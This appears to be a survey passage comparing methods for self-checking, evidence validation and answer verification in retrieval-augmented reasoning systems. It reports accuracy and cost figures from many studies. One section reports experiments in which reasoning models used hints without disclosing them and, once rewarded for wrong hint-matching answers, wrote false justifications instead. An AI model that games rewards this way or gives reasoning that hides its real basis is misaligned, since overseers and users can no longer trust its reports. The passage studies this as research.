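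| Model | Correct step from another model | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 32% | 66% | 665% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1% | 10% | 15% | 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 8% | 16% | 18% | 167% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 404% | 390% | 392% | 625% |

For most models, a false fact lengthened the trace much less than irrelevant text did, which matters when a pipeline inserts search results into a trace. Phi-4's traces grew about fivefold even after a correct step, so errors can't explain most of their growth.

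Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common just after the changes. When the researchers instead had another model paraphrase the trace in a more confident style, these expressions became rarer, most models wrote much less, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step or a false fact raised recovery by about one point or less, probably because the models already tended to question such errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check solutions also became better at correcting partly corrupted traces.

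The high recovery rates probably overstate how well models correct their own mistakes, because the models had already solved every problem and another model wrote the inserted errors. Some of the "errors" may not have been wrong. The paper's example of a wrong step correctly restates the problem: putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number adds 500 to it.

### Reviewing facts

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a model can check an answer by substituting it into an equation or trying another method. A model that rechecks the date of John Mylopoulos's AAAI fellowship can only use its memory, and may invent more support for its guess. Consistent with this difference, Stav and colleagues found that reviews helped more on BBEH tasks whose answers were easier to verify.

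*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on factual questions. The researchers trained ordinary models to answer a question, ask themselves a related one, and then answer the original question again. The model abstains if its two answers to the original question conflict. Some training examples included false answers, but the researchers excluded these from the training objective so that the models would not learn them.

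On closed-book TriviaQA questions, this review cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%. Correct answers also fell, from 77.0% to 74.3%, and abstentions rose from about 1% to 16%. The review therefore helped the model withhold wrong answers but did not help it find more correct ones. Abstaining when several sampled answers disagreed worked nearly as well for this model, with 74.0% correct and 11.3% wrong, but it discarded many more correct answers for some of the other models.

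In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined whether deliberation changes reasoning models' answers to recall questions at all. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer partway through the model's trace. They tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that mostly require recall. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout.

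In one of these traces, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Doubts and changes of direction were about twice as common in the traces where the probe was less confident, however, so at least some of them reflect real uncertainty. On harder science questions, the answer emerged more gradually as the model reasoned.

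### Written checks that may not reflect the real reasoning

A trace can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in only 25% of its traces and R1 in 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

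In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

These experiments show that a trace can contain a plausible justification that isn't the reason for the answer. So when a model writes "I have verified this date," that is weak evidence that the date is right, or even that the model checked it. The experiments were artificial, though, and harder tasks might force a model to write down more of its real reasoning. They also tested hidden influences, so they don't show how often a model claims to have checked something when it hasn't. A developer can test whether a review step works by giving it a mix of answers known to be right or wrong and counting how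 many of each it rejects.

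## Validating intermediate and final answers against evidence

Unlike self-reflection, validation against retrieved text can bring in facts the model never learned. A system can run this check after each search, while the model is still reasoning, or just before it responds. Checking early can catch an error before later steps build on it, while checking late lets the system compare complete answers.

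### After each search

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-RAR*, trained a model to judge what it has found after every search. The model thinks, writes a query and receives the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It then writes a short evaluation, which identifies the text that supports the answer if the evidence is sufficient, or states what is missing to guide the next query. For the Kafka question, the first evaluation might note that the biography gives Prague but that the river is still unknown.

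The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO. The reward is 1 for a final answer that exactly matches the reference, and 0.1 for a wrong final answer if the correct one appears anywhere in the evaluations. The table gives the better version's average exact match on three single-hop and four multi-hop question sets. Search-R1 learns to search from a reward for correct answers only, and AutoRefine, the strongest competitor, also learns to refine the documents after each search.

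| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| AutoRefine | 51.2 | 32.5 | 40.5 |
| Eval-RAR without the evaluation reward | 48.4 | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| Eval-RAR | 51.8 | 33.4 | 41.3 |

The lead over AutoRefine is less than a point, and almost half of it comes from three extra correct answers on Bamboogle's 125 questions. The evaluation reward made a larger difference, especially on multi-hop questions. But the reward doesn't measure whether the model's judgement was right. A model could earn it by copying several names from the passages if one of them happens to be the answer. A model that correctly recognises that the evidence is missing gets no reward.

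Some of the gain may also come from searching more. By the end of training, Eval-RAR ran more than two searches per question, while the matching version of Search-R1 stayed close to one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that writing evaluations requires more computation, but they did not measure how much.

*Reflective RAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model label each search result as useful, redundant or confusing. If the model labels the latest result confusing and then tries to answer, the system makes it search or reason at least once more. With a 7B model, this rule raised exact match from 35.6 to 37.7 on Natural Questions and from 26.7 to 30.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Forcing an extra search regardless of the label gave 37.3 and 31.3. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the extra search therefore explains the gain, and the label mainly avoids unnecessary searches.

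Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding the labels directly during training. The model learned to label too many results as useful, so they went back to rewarding only the answer and its format.

### During the reasoning trace

False facts in a reasoning trace tend to go with wrong answers, even when the question is the same. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, try to remove them while the model is still reasoning. After each paragraph of the trace:

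1. A second model lists the factual claims that matter to the question.
2. The system searches once with the question and once with each claim, and keeps up to three passages per search.
3. The second model corrects any facts that the passages show to be wrong and leaves the rest of the paragraph alone.
4. The reasoning model continues from the corrected text.

This can happen up to ten times per question. One test question asked when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. Without search, the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, named Jim Abrahams as the director and gave a birthday for him. With CheckRLM, the model suggested David Zucker in its first paragraph, and the checker replaced him with the real director, Melanie Mayron. The model then guessed that she was born on July 21, 1968, and the next check searched for that claim and corrected the date to October 20, 1952.

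The researchers also tried checking the trace only after it was complete. By then, it contained a birthday for Abrahams, so the system searched for Abrahams's birthday. The checker corrected the director's name to Mayron but had no passage with Mayron's birthday, and the final answer was 1965.

The next table compares the F1 scores of both versions with those of Search-o1, the strongest competitor. QwQ-32B did the reasoning in every case, and Llama-3.3-70B did the checking. IIRC contains questions about incomplete Wikipedia passages.

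| Question set | Search-o1 | Checked after the trace | Checked during the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.0 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 71.4 | 60.2 | 73.4 |
| MuSiQue | 33.3 | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| IIRC | 29.2 | 32.2 | 33.1 |
| SimpleQA (500 questions) | 35.4 | 38.3 | 40.0 |

Checking early added 7 to 13 points on the first three sets but only 1.7 on SimpleQA, where few questions have a second step that an earlier mistake could affect. As in the Mayron example, early checks also lead to better searches, so timing isn't the only difference between the two versions.

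CheckRLM's gain over Search-o1 depends heavily on the checker. Averaged over F1 and exact match on all five sets, CheckRLM scored 45.4 with the 70B checker, while Search-o1 scored 41.5. With smaller Qwen checkers, CheckRLM scored 40.5 (14B), 39.8 (32B) and 37.8 (8B), all below Search-o1, which needs no second model. Training the 14B checker on examples of good and bad claim lists and corrections raised CheckRLM's average to about 42.6. Simplifying either of the checker's two tasks also did less harm with the 70B checker, lowering F1 on HotpotQA by at most 3.4 points, compared with up to 9.4 points with the untrained 14B checker.

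Adding a summary of the retrieved text to each correction didn't help, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it lowered F1 by 1.9 points. When the search found nothing relevant, the summary often included that result, which sometimes led the reasoning model to treat the question as unanswerable and stop searching.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, Xu and colleagues report 1,364 tokens and 3.3 seconds per question for CheckRLM, compared with 2,009 tokens and 3.9 seconds for Search-o1. QwQ-32B answering from memory used 911 tokens and 1.8 seconds. CheckRLM's token count looks too low to include everything the checker reads, which could be three passages for every claim in every paragraph.

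### Before the response

A system that has already produced several answers can use evidence to choose among them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, do this for questions with many conditions, where a wrong answer may satisfy most of them. A model first splits the question into separate checks. For the Kafka question, these would be that Kafka was born in a certain city and that the proposed river flows through it. The same model then searches for an answer, and in a fresh search looks for evidence on each check, labelling it supported, contradicted or not found. The answer's score is

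score = number of supported checks / number of checks

If every check is supported, the system returns the answer immediately. Otherwise, it tries again, up to a set number of attempts, and returns the answer with the highest score. If an attempt repeats an earlier answer, the system reuses the earlier result.

The researchers tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 564 questions from four sets: BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSearchQA, the Chinese set xbench-DeepSearch, and the search questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The table gives accuracy with up to four attempts. The third column shows the strongest alternative, in which the model reads all four of its answers and writes a final one.

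| Model | One attempt | Most common of four answers | Final answer written from all four | FineVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 60.1% | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 73.1% | 76.8% | 76.9% |

FineVerify clearly beats a single attempt, but its lead over the strongest alternative is six questions for GPT-5 mini and one for Gemini. Its advantage is clearer with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while the other methods improved slowly or levelled off. With twelve attempts, GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5 in the same test.

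Missing evidence was the most useful warning sign. When the researchers counted "not found" as a pass, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above that of a single attempt. Giving it half a point made almost no difference. In a small sample of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, evidence supported 43% of the checks, contradicted 5% and was missing for the rest. A validator that rejects only contradicted answers would therefore miss most errors of this kind. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the 266 labels they checked from the two models.

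When at least one of GPT-5 mini's four answers was right, FineVerify chose a right one 90.7% of the time on average, and 99.2% on BrowseComp-Plus. The last figure implies that all four answers were wrong on about 39% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. FineVerify still returned a wrong answer to those questions because it has no option to abstain. It could decline to answer when scores are low, but the experiments measure only accuracy, so they don't show how well this would work.

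FineVerify cost an average of $0.45 per question with GPT-5 mini. A single attempt cost $0.11, four attempts without checking cost $0.41, and writing a final answer from all four cost $0.48. Repeated searching accounts for most of the cost, and stopping early saves some of it. On GAIA, FineVerify was cheaper than four unchecked attempts.

The checks also exposed errors in the test. The BrowseComp-Plus question about a film discussed in a 2023 article was originally written as if the article's author had also won an architecture medal. FineVerify found no evidence for this, and the researchers confirmed that the medal winner was a different person with the same name. The researchers corrected ten such problems among their 200 questions, and these corrections could have favoured their own method. On 150 other questions that they left uncorrected, FineVerify scored 64.0% and the next best method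 63.3%, a difference of one question.

### Classifying support

All these systems have to judge whether a text supports a claim, not just whether it is relevant. For example, a report that Apple's shares reached a record high because of strong international sales is relevant to the claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise. The report doesn't support that claim, though the claim may be true.

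In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to judge whether a document supports a claim. The model reasons about the document and the claim, then classifies the claim as grounded or hallucinated, with a justification. A claim counts as hallucinated if the document contradicts it or doesn't cover it. The model was trained on about 75,000 pairs of responses to prefer the reasoning and verdict of a 32B model to those of a 0.6B one.

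The researchers measured balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of eleven datasets, including RAGTruth, which covers answers written from retrieved documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of grounded claims the model accepts and the share of hallucinated claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50% on average.

| Model | All eleven sets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard | 75.7% | 84.0% |
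| HalluGuard with reasoning turned off | 67.6% | about 62% |
| Qwen3-4B before this training, with reasoning | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B, a checker that gives no explanation | 77.4% | 84.0% |

Turning reasoning off lowered the average by 8.1 points and the RAGTruth score by 21.8. Training added much less (0.3 points on RAGTruth), so Qwen3-4B already had most of this ability when it reasoned. MiniCheck-7B did at least as well without writing out any reasoning, but is nearly twice as large.

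The drop may overstate the value of reasoning because the researchers marked every response that broke the required format as wrong. HalluGuard had trained only on examples with reasoning, so it may have made more formatting errors without it. Such errors can lower scores substantially, as with the 0.6B model, which averaged 35%, far worse than guessing.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one trained to write a short explanation before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The model that explained first scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact and 64.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The verdict-only model scored 57.5% on LLM-AggreFact and 21.7% on SciFact, and 21.7% is too far below chance to reflect poor judgement alone. Reasoning helped only after training; asking the original Gemma model to think step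 by step lowered its LLM-AggreFact score from 55.7% to 51.4%.

ThinknCheck was most accurate when its explanations were of medium length. It accepted too many claims when its explanations were very short, often because the claims repeated the document's wording, and rejected too many when its explanations were very long. Rao and colleagues point out that harder claims also need longer explanations, so the length may not have caused the errors.

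These results look more favorable to reasoning than those on ranking passages one at a time, probably in part because the tasks differ. A support check needs only the right verdict, not a fine-grained score. It may also require combining several sentences or noticing a changed detail, which gives the model something to reason through.

### How a validator changes the results

Suppose a system drafts answers to 100 questions and 70 are correct. A validator passes 90% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. It therefore releases 63 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, 72 in total, and rejects 7 correct answers and 21 wrong ones. The precision of the released answers is 63/72, or 87.5%. In general, if *a* is the accuracy of the drafts, *p* the share of correct drafts that pass and *q* the share of wrong ones that pass,

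precision = ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

Precision is higher than the original accuracy whenever p is greater than q, so even a poor validator can raise it. But users get 63 correct answers instead of 70. If the system abstains on the other 28 questions, the hallucination ratio falls from 30% to 9%. Under the earlier scoring rule, the validator is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a third of a point, since it removes three wrong answers for every correct one it removes.

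On RAGTruth, HalluGuard similarly passed 91% of grounded claims and 22% of hallucinated ones. Because 92% of the claims were already grounded, filtering raised that share only to 98%. Of the 2,380 claims that HalluGuard flagged, 59% were grounded. A validator checking mostly correct answers can reject more correct answers than wrong ones, even when its error rates look good.

The system can recover some of the lost answers by retrying the rejected questions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) showed that if a system keeps trying until the validator accepts an answer, its accuracy approaches the validator's precision. They call the difference between this precision and the original accuracy the *verifier gain*, which is 17.5 points in this example. In tests of 144 pairs of models, the verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts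 than with three.

However, rejected questions are likely to be harder than average. The table therefore includes a retry that is right only 30% of the time.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Validator, no retry | 63 | 9 | 28 |
| One retry, right 70% of the time | 80.6 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| One retry, right 30% of the time | 70.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Retries until accepted, each right 70% of the time | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

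Every retry gives the validator another chance to pass a wrong answer. With harder questions, one retry brings the number of correct answers back to about 70 but adds about 6 wrong ones. The system still gives half as many wrong answers as it would without a validator. A retry should be more likely to succeed if the system first searches for new evidence than if the same model tries again with the same passages.

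### Mistakes that the answerer and validator share

The calculation assumes that the validator passes 30% of wrong answers, whatever their source. But a model that checks its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own.

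Applying those odds to the validator above gives the following results. It still passes 63 correct answers in every row.

| Validator | Wrong answers that pass | Answers released | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 72 | 87.5% |
| Odds of passing a wrong answer 2.32 times higher | 50% | 78 | 81% |
| Odds of passing a wrong answer 8.53 times higher | 79% | 87 | 73% |
| Can't tell wrong answers from correct ones | 90% | 90 | 70% |

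In the last row, the validator removes correct and wrong answers in equal proportion, so the system loses seven correct answers and the remaining answers are no more reliable. Retrying may not help either, because a model that has misunderstood a question can produce and accept the same answer again. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and the models corrected only 1.5–5.9%.

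Hiding the original answer from a validator doesn't make the validator independent. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the same error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. In a narrower check, the model found a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then looked for that detail without knowing which answer it would support. With this check, the share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the answer.

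These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a text pipeline. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, but they had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, did worse on medical images than on general ones, and validated answers using only the image that the answerer had already misread. A validator that runs its own searches has a better chance of finding something that conflicts with a wrong answer.

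Lu, Teehan and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, without retrieved documents. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by related models, and most from checks by models of a different family. A model gained less from a checker whose answers were more like its own. Training for reasoning made models better at checking other families' answers but reduced the gain from checking their own. This fits Stav and colleagues' suggestion that strong models already correct themselves while reasoning. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

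This may also explain CheckRLM's results. The checkers that did worse than Search-o1 were all Qwen models, like the reasoning model they checked, while the successful one was a Llama model. The Llama checker was also the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effects of model family and size. But size alone would not explain why the 32B Qwen checker did slightly worse than the 14B one.

FineVerify, on the other hand, works well with one model in both roles. It runs a new search for each narrow check, which should make the model less likely to repeat its original mistake. Its task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to score a correct answer above the wrong ones, whereas a validator with a single draft has to decide whether to release it. The researchers did not test a verifier from another model family, which might work even better.

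Even an independent validator can be misled if it reads the same false page as the answerer, such as one that gives Vienna as Kafka's birthplace. More thinking may not prevent this. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources, with thinking on and off. In both modes, all four gave sources with specious numbers about as much credit as sources with a plausible method. To catch an error in a source, a validator needs evidence from an independent source.

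## Complete pipelines: measured gains, remaining errors and cost

A complete pipeline makes several model calls per question, so it may beat a simpler system only because it searches and computes more. A fair test would give both systems the same budget. The FineVerify paper came close to this by testing an alternative that cost about as much per question, and the alternative was nearly as accurate. Most studies of complete pipelines make no such comparison, and most report only accuracy, not false answers or abstentions.

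### Searching until the evidence is complete

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) combines most of the stages in one loop. A model splits the question into up to four searches, discards irrelevant passages, and checks the rest against a list of facts needed to answer the question. The next searches target only the facts still missing. After at most three rounds, the model answers from the collected evidence alone, with instructions to say if that evidence is insufficient.

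In the main comparison, FAIR-RAG and all but one of the competing systems used Llama-3-8B for every stage. This model has no reasoning training, so the experiment tests how the stages are arranged, not the effect of long thinking. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, on 1,000 questions from each set.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
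|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 59.8 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 79.5 |
| Best of six other systems | 64.6 | 48.8 | 41.6 | 80.4 |
| FAIR-RAG, one round | 62.8 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 82.1 |
| FAIR-RAG, up to three rounds | 69.7 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 83.9 |

The paper's headline result is larger, an F1 of 45.3 on HotpotQA against 37.0 for the strongest iterative competitor. The version that scored 45.3 used bigger models for some steps, although Llama alone reached 44.7. F1 also penalizes long answers. IRCoT, which searches after each step of its reasoning, scored only 8.7 on HotpotQA even though the judge accepted 63% of its answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the judge accepted more of IRCoT's answers than FAIR-RAG's.

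One round already takes about five model calls and nearly 10,000 tokens per question. The next table gives the price of allowing two more.

| | Gain in judged accuracy | Extra tokens per question | Extra tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6.9 points | 7,494 | about 110,000 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 3.6 points | 9,989 | about 280,000 |
| MuSiQue | 5.6 points | 10,549 | about 190,000 |
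| TriviaQA | 1.8 points | 4,431 | about 250,000 |

The TriviaQA gain is small enough to be noise. Another judge, which ranked the answers to each TriviaQA question, placed those from a single round highest and those from each further round lower. Accuracy didn't fall, so the extra evidence probably just made the answers less clear.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues also had a language model grade the individual components. The sufficiency check was right on 72% of HotpotQA questions and 82–83% of those in the other two multi-hop sets, but on only 54% in TriviaQA. The filter's F1 score for sorting relevant passages from irrelevant ones ranged from 55% to 76%. These figures don't measure how much each component adds to the final answers. Aghajani Asl and colleagues chose not to test a version that replaced the sufficiency check with a fixed number of rounds, arguing that it would resemble existing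 systems. They also didn't give the competitors an equal number of calls. The gain from repeated search is fairly clear on multi-hop questions, but it is unclear whether the checklist is responsible.

### Deciding when to search again

Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectiveRAG*, offer better evidence on this point. Their controller is a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It judges whether the retrieved passages are sufficient and, if they aren't, rewrites the query. A formula then scores each chunk of text:

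score = similarity to the query − average similarity to the other chunks

The system keeps the top 70%, and GPT-4-turbo writes the answer. Verma and colleagues hid the useful passages among 50 million from the web to make retrieval hard. The table gives exact-match scores on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. DeepRAG uses a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning to control the searches.

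| System | Exact match | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 52.3 | 820 ms |
| DeepRAG | 60.4 | 1,650 ms |
| ReflectiveRAG | 63.1 | 838 ms |
| ReflectiveRAG without the controller | 53.2 | 814 ms |
| ReflectiveRAG without chunk filtering | 55.9 | 835 ms |
| ReflectiveRAG with three fixed rounds | 59.1 | 1,090 ms |

The last row compares always running three rounds with letting the controller decide when to stop, a comparison missing from FAIR-RAG. Always running three rounds took longer and did worse. On HotpotQA, ReflectiveRAG scored 54.2, against 49.3 for DeepRAG and 41.8 for a single search.

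Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the design. Verma and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of queries trigger reflection, yet removing the controller lowers exact match by almost 10 points. Roughly half of the affected questions must therefore have gone from wrong to right, which is a surprisingly high rate for such a small model. The reported delay of 18 milliseconds is also puzzling, because even a 1.5B model could write only a few tokens in that time. The controller probably gives little more than a verdict. If so, ReflectiveRAG supports checking whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient, but not extended reasoning. The paper does not report abstentions or false answers.

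*Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke, October 2026) describes a system that makes the loop easier to inspect. The model drafts an answer, marks missing information and writes follow-up questions, which guide a second search and a revision. An optional judge links each claim to its evidence, and a controller can then finish, search again, revise or abstain.

In a simulated ambulance case, the system produced a checklist for a suspected stroke. It marked the patient's blood glucose and the time symptoms began as "not specified" and turned them into questions for the crew. When the context cut off an inventory quantity after "10 ...", the system reported the gap instead of guessing the rest.

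Broszio and colleagues present only case studies, with no baselines, accuracy figures or ablations, and they state that the case studies do not show a reduction in hallucination. Some reports attributed statements to the wrong source, particularly when the record of an incident grew long. The system is meant for local devices, but the model named in most of the runs, gpt-oss-120b, is large. It ran on a laptop with 128 GB of memory and took minutes per request.

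### Where the remaining errors come from

Searching until the evidence is complete helps only with errors caused by missing evidence. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) measured how common these errors are in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to search as it reasons, rewarding only correct answers. For each question the model got wrong, GPT-4o judged whether the retrieved text and the reasoning together were sufficient to reach the correct answer. The shares below match the overall split for 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model got 239 of 500 questions wrong.

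| Evidence | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | The model mistook an irrelevant result for the thing in the question | 30.2% |
| Insufficient | The model stopped with only part of the evidence | 22.1% |
| Sufficient | The reasoning did not follow the evidence | 16.4% |
| Sufficient | The reasoning used the evidence but reached the wrong conclusion | 25.6% |
| Sufficient | The reasoning was right but the answer did not match it | 5.7% |

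In one case with insufficient evidence, the model had to find the birthplace of the founder of Leister Technologies, but gave the birthplace of Louis Leitz, who founded a different company. In another case, with sufficient evidence, it had the birth years of two film directors, 1936 and 1923, but concluded that the one born in 1936 was older.

On MuSiQue, the harder set, 69% of the 407 errors came from insufficient evidence. Search was therefore the larger problem on both sets, but in almost half of the 2WikiMultihopQA errors, the model had enough evidence to answer correctly.

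He and colleagues then built TIRESRAG-R1 to address all of these failures. After answering, the model can reflect, search again and give a second answer. Training adds a point when the model changes a wrong answer to a right one and subtracts a point for the reverse. It also rewards gathering enough evidence and reasoning well. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over four multi-hop datasets.

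| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 33.8 |
| TIRESRAG-R1 | 39.3 |
| TIRESRAG-R1 without the reflection reward | 31.5 |
| TIRESRAG-R1 without the evidence reward | 31.4 |
| TIRESRAG-R1 without the reasoning reward | 34.3 |

Removing the reflection reward lowered the score by 7.8 points, but reflection itself probably contributes less than that. Without this reward, the system did worse than the model trained with none of the additions, so the remaining rewards seem to work badly without it. The ablation also changes the training, and the model can still give a second answer. He and colleagues don't report how many answers reflection corrected or spoiled, and they acknowledge that few training examples required reflection.

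Longer thinking can't explain TIRESRAG-R1's gain. It averaged 274 reasoning tokens and 2.35 searches per question, compared with 324 tokens and 2.93 searches for the model rewarded only for correct answers. All of these results come from 3B models.

### Answering afresh from the source text

Newer and larger models also fail when they have the evidence they need. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, September 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop sets. With the paper's own system, 2,758 of the 6,000 answers failed exact match, though exact match probably rejected some correct answers. The model had read every paragraph it needed in 1,510 of those cases and had missed at least one in the other 1,248. Repeating the final step with the missing paragraphs added turned 27% of these 1,248 answers into exact matches, compared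 with about 1% when it was repeated with the original evidence.

One question was to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as her sister, which makes Mary his aunt. Reflexion, a system that retries with written feedback on its failures, read both facts but named the mother in all five attempts. Another system, which verifies each step before taking it, also read both facts but then moved on to other branches of the family. It used 66 model calls and named an unrelated woman.

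As a remedy, Diehl and Lim separate collecting evidence from answering. The model chooses up to six paragraphs to read while keeping lists of what it still needs and what it has concluded. The system then discards both lists and any proposed answer. A new call to the same model receives only the question and the text of the chosen paragraphs, so a mistaken conclusion can influence the answer only by affecting which paragraphs were chosen.

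The table averages the results over both models and all three question sets.

| System | F1 | Model calls per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run that reads and answers | 47.9 | 3.2 | $3.11 |
| Verification of every step | 47.5 | 35.3 | $26.81 |
| Up to five attempts with feedback | 58.6 | 12.4 | $11.49–12.74 |
| Evidence-Inference Reconstruction | 66.9 | 4.9 | $7.38 |

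Verifying every step used eleven times as many calls as the simplest system and was no more accurate. The verifiers received no new evidence, so this is a form of self-reflection. The repeated attempts did better, but they relied on an outside program that compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped at the first exact match. A real system would not have the reference answer.

Evidence-Inference Reconstruction correctly answered about 23 more questions per hundred than the simplest system, measured by exact match, at a cost of just under two cents per additional correct answer. Some of that gain comes from formatting, because the simplest system more often returned answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. Excluding unreadable answers, the F1 gains ranged from 4 to 31 points across the six combinations of model and question set.

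A further test, in which the models searched 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs to answer the HotpotQA questions, allows a more direct comparison within the same runs. The fresh answer scored higher than the one proposed during the search, by 21.2 F1 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 with Haiku 4.5. Some of this gain may not come from better reasoning, because a prompt devoted to answering may also produce shorter answers that match the reference better.

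An even simpler system did almost as well on the original test. Diehl and Lim gave the model all ten or twenty paragraphs supplied with each question and asked for an answer in one call. Its average F1 was 65.6, only 1.3 points lower. Choosing paragraphs raised scores by about 6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but with GPT-4.1 Mini it lowered them by 3 points on HotpotQA. A multi-step pipeline may add little when all the evidence fits easily into one prompt, but a large collection of documents won't fit.

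Reading more helped only when questions needed many paragraphs. Raising the reading limit from six to ten improved Haiku 4.5's F1 on MuSiQue by 3.4 points but required 15% more calls. The extra calls produced no detectable gain on the other two datasets.

### Arranging the evidence without a reasoning model

If many failures happen after the evidence has been retrieved, a reasoning model might be useful mainly for connecting the facts. In *LiR3AG*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same benefit without a reasoning model. GPT-4o mini removes irrelevant passages, puts the rest in the order the question requires, and turns them into numbered steps. Qwen3-8B then answers from these steps with thinking switched off.

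The table compares F1 scores with those of ordinary RAG, where Qwen3 reads the retrieved passages directly.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 40.3 | 48.9 | 61.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 44.5 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 50.1 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 41.0 |
| LiR3AG with Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 52.1 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 46.4 |

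Thinking can help a model that reads the passages directly. It added 14 points for Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue but almost nothing on MultiHop-RAG. LiR3AG beat even the 32B model with thinking on, which seems to show that a pipeline doesn't need a reasoning model.

But much of LiR3AG's performance may come from GPT-4o mini, which Chen and colleagues never tested alone on the questions. Without the retriever, LiR3AG still scored 29.3 on MuSiQue. Qwen3-8B scored 10.9 when answering from memory without thinking, so GPT-4o mini was evidently adding facts from its own weights.

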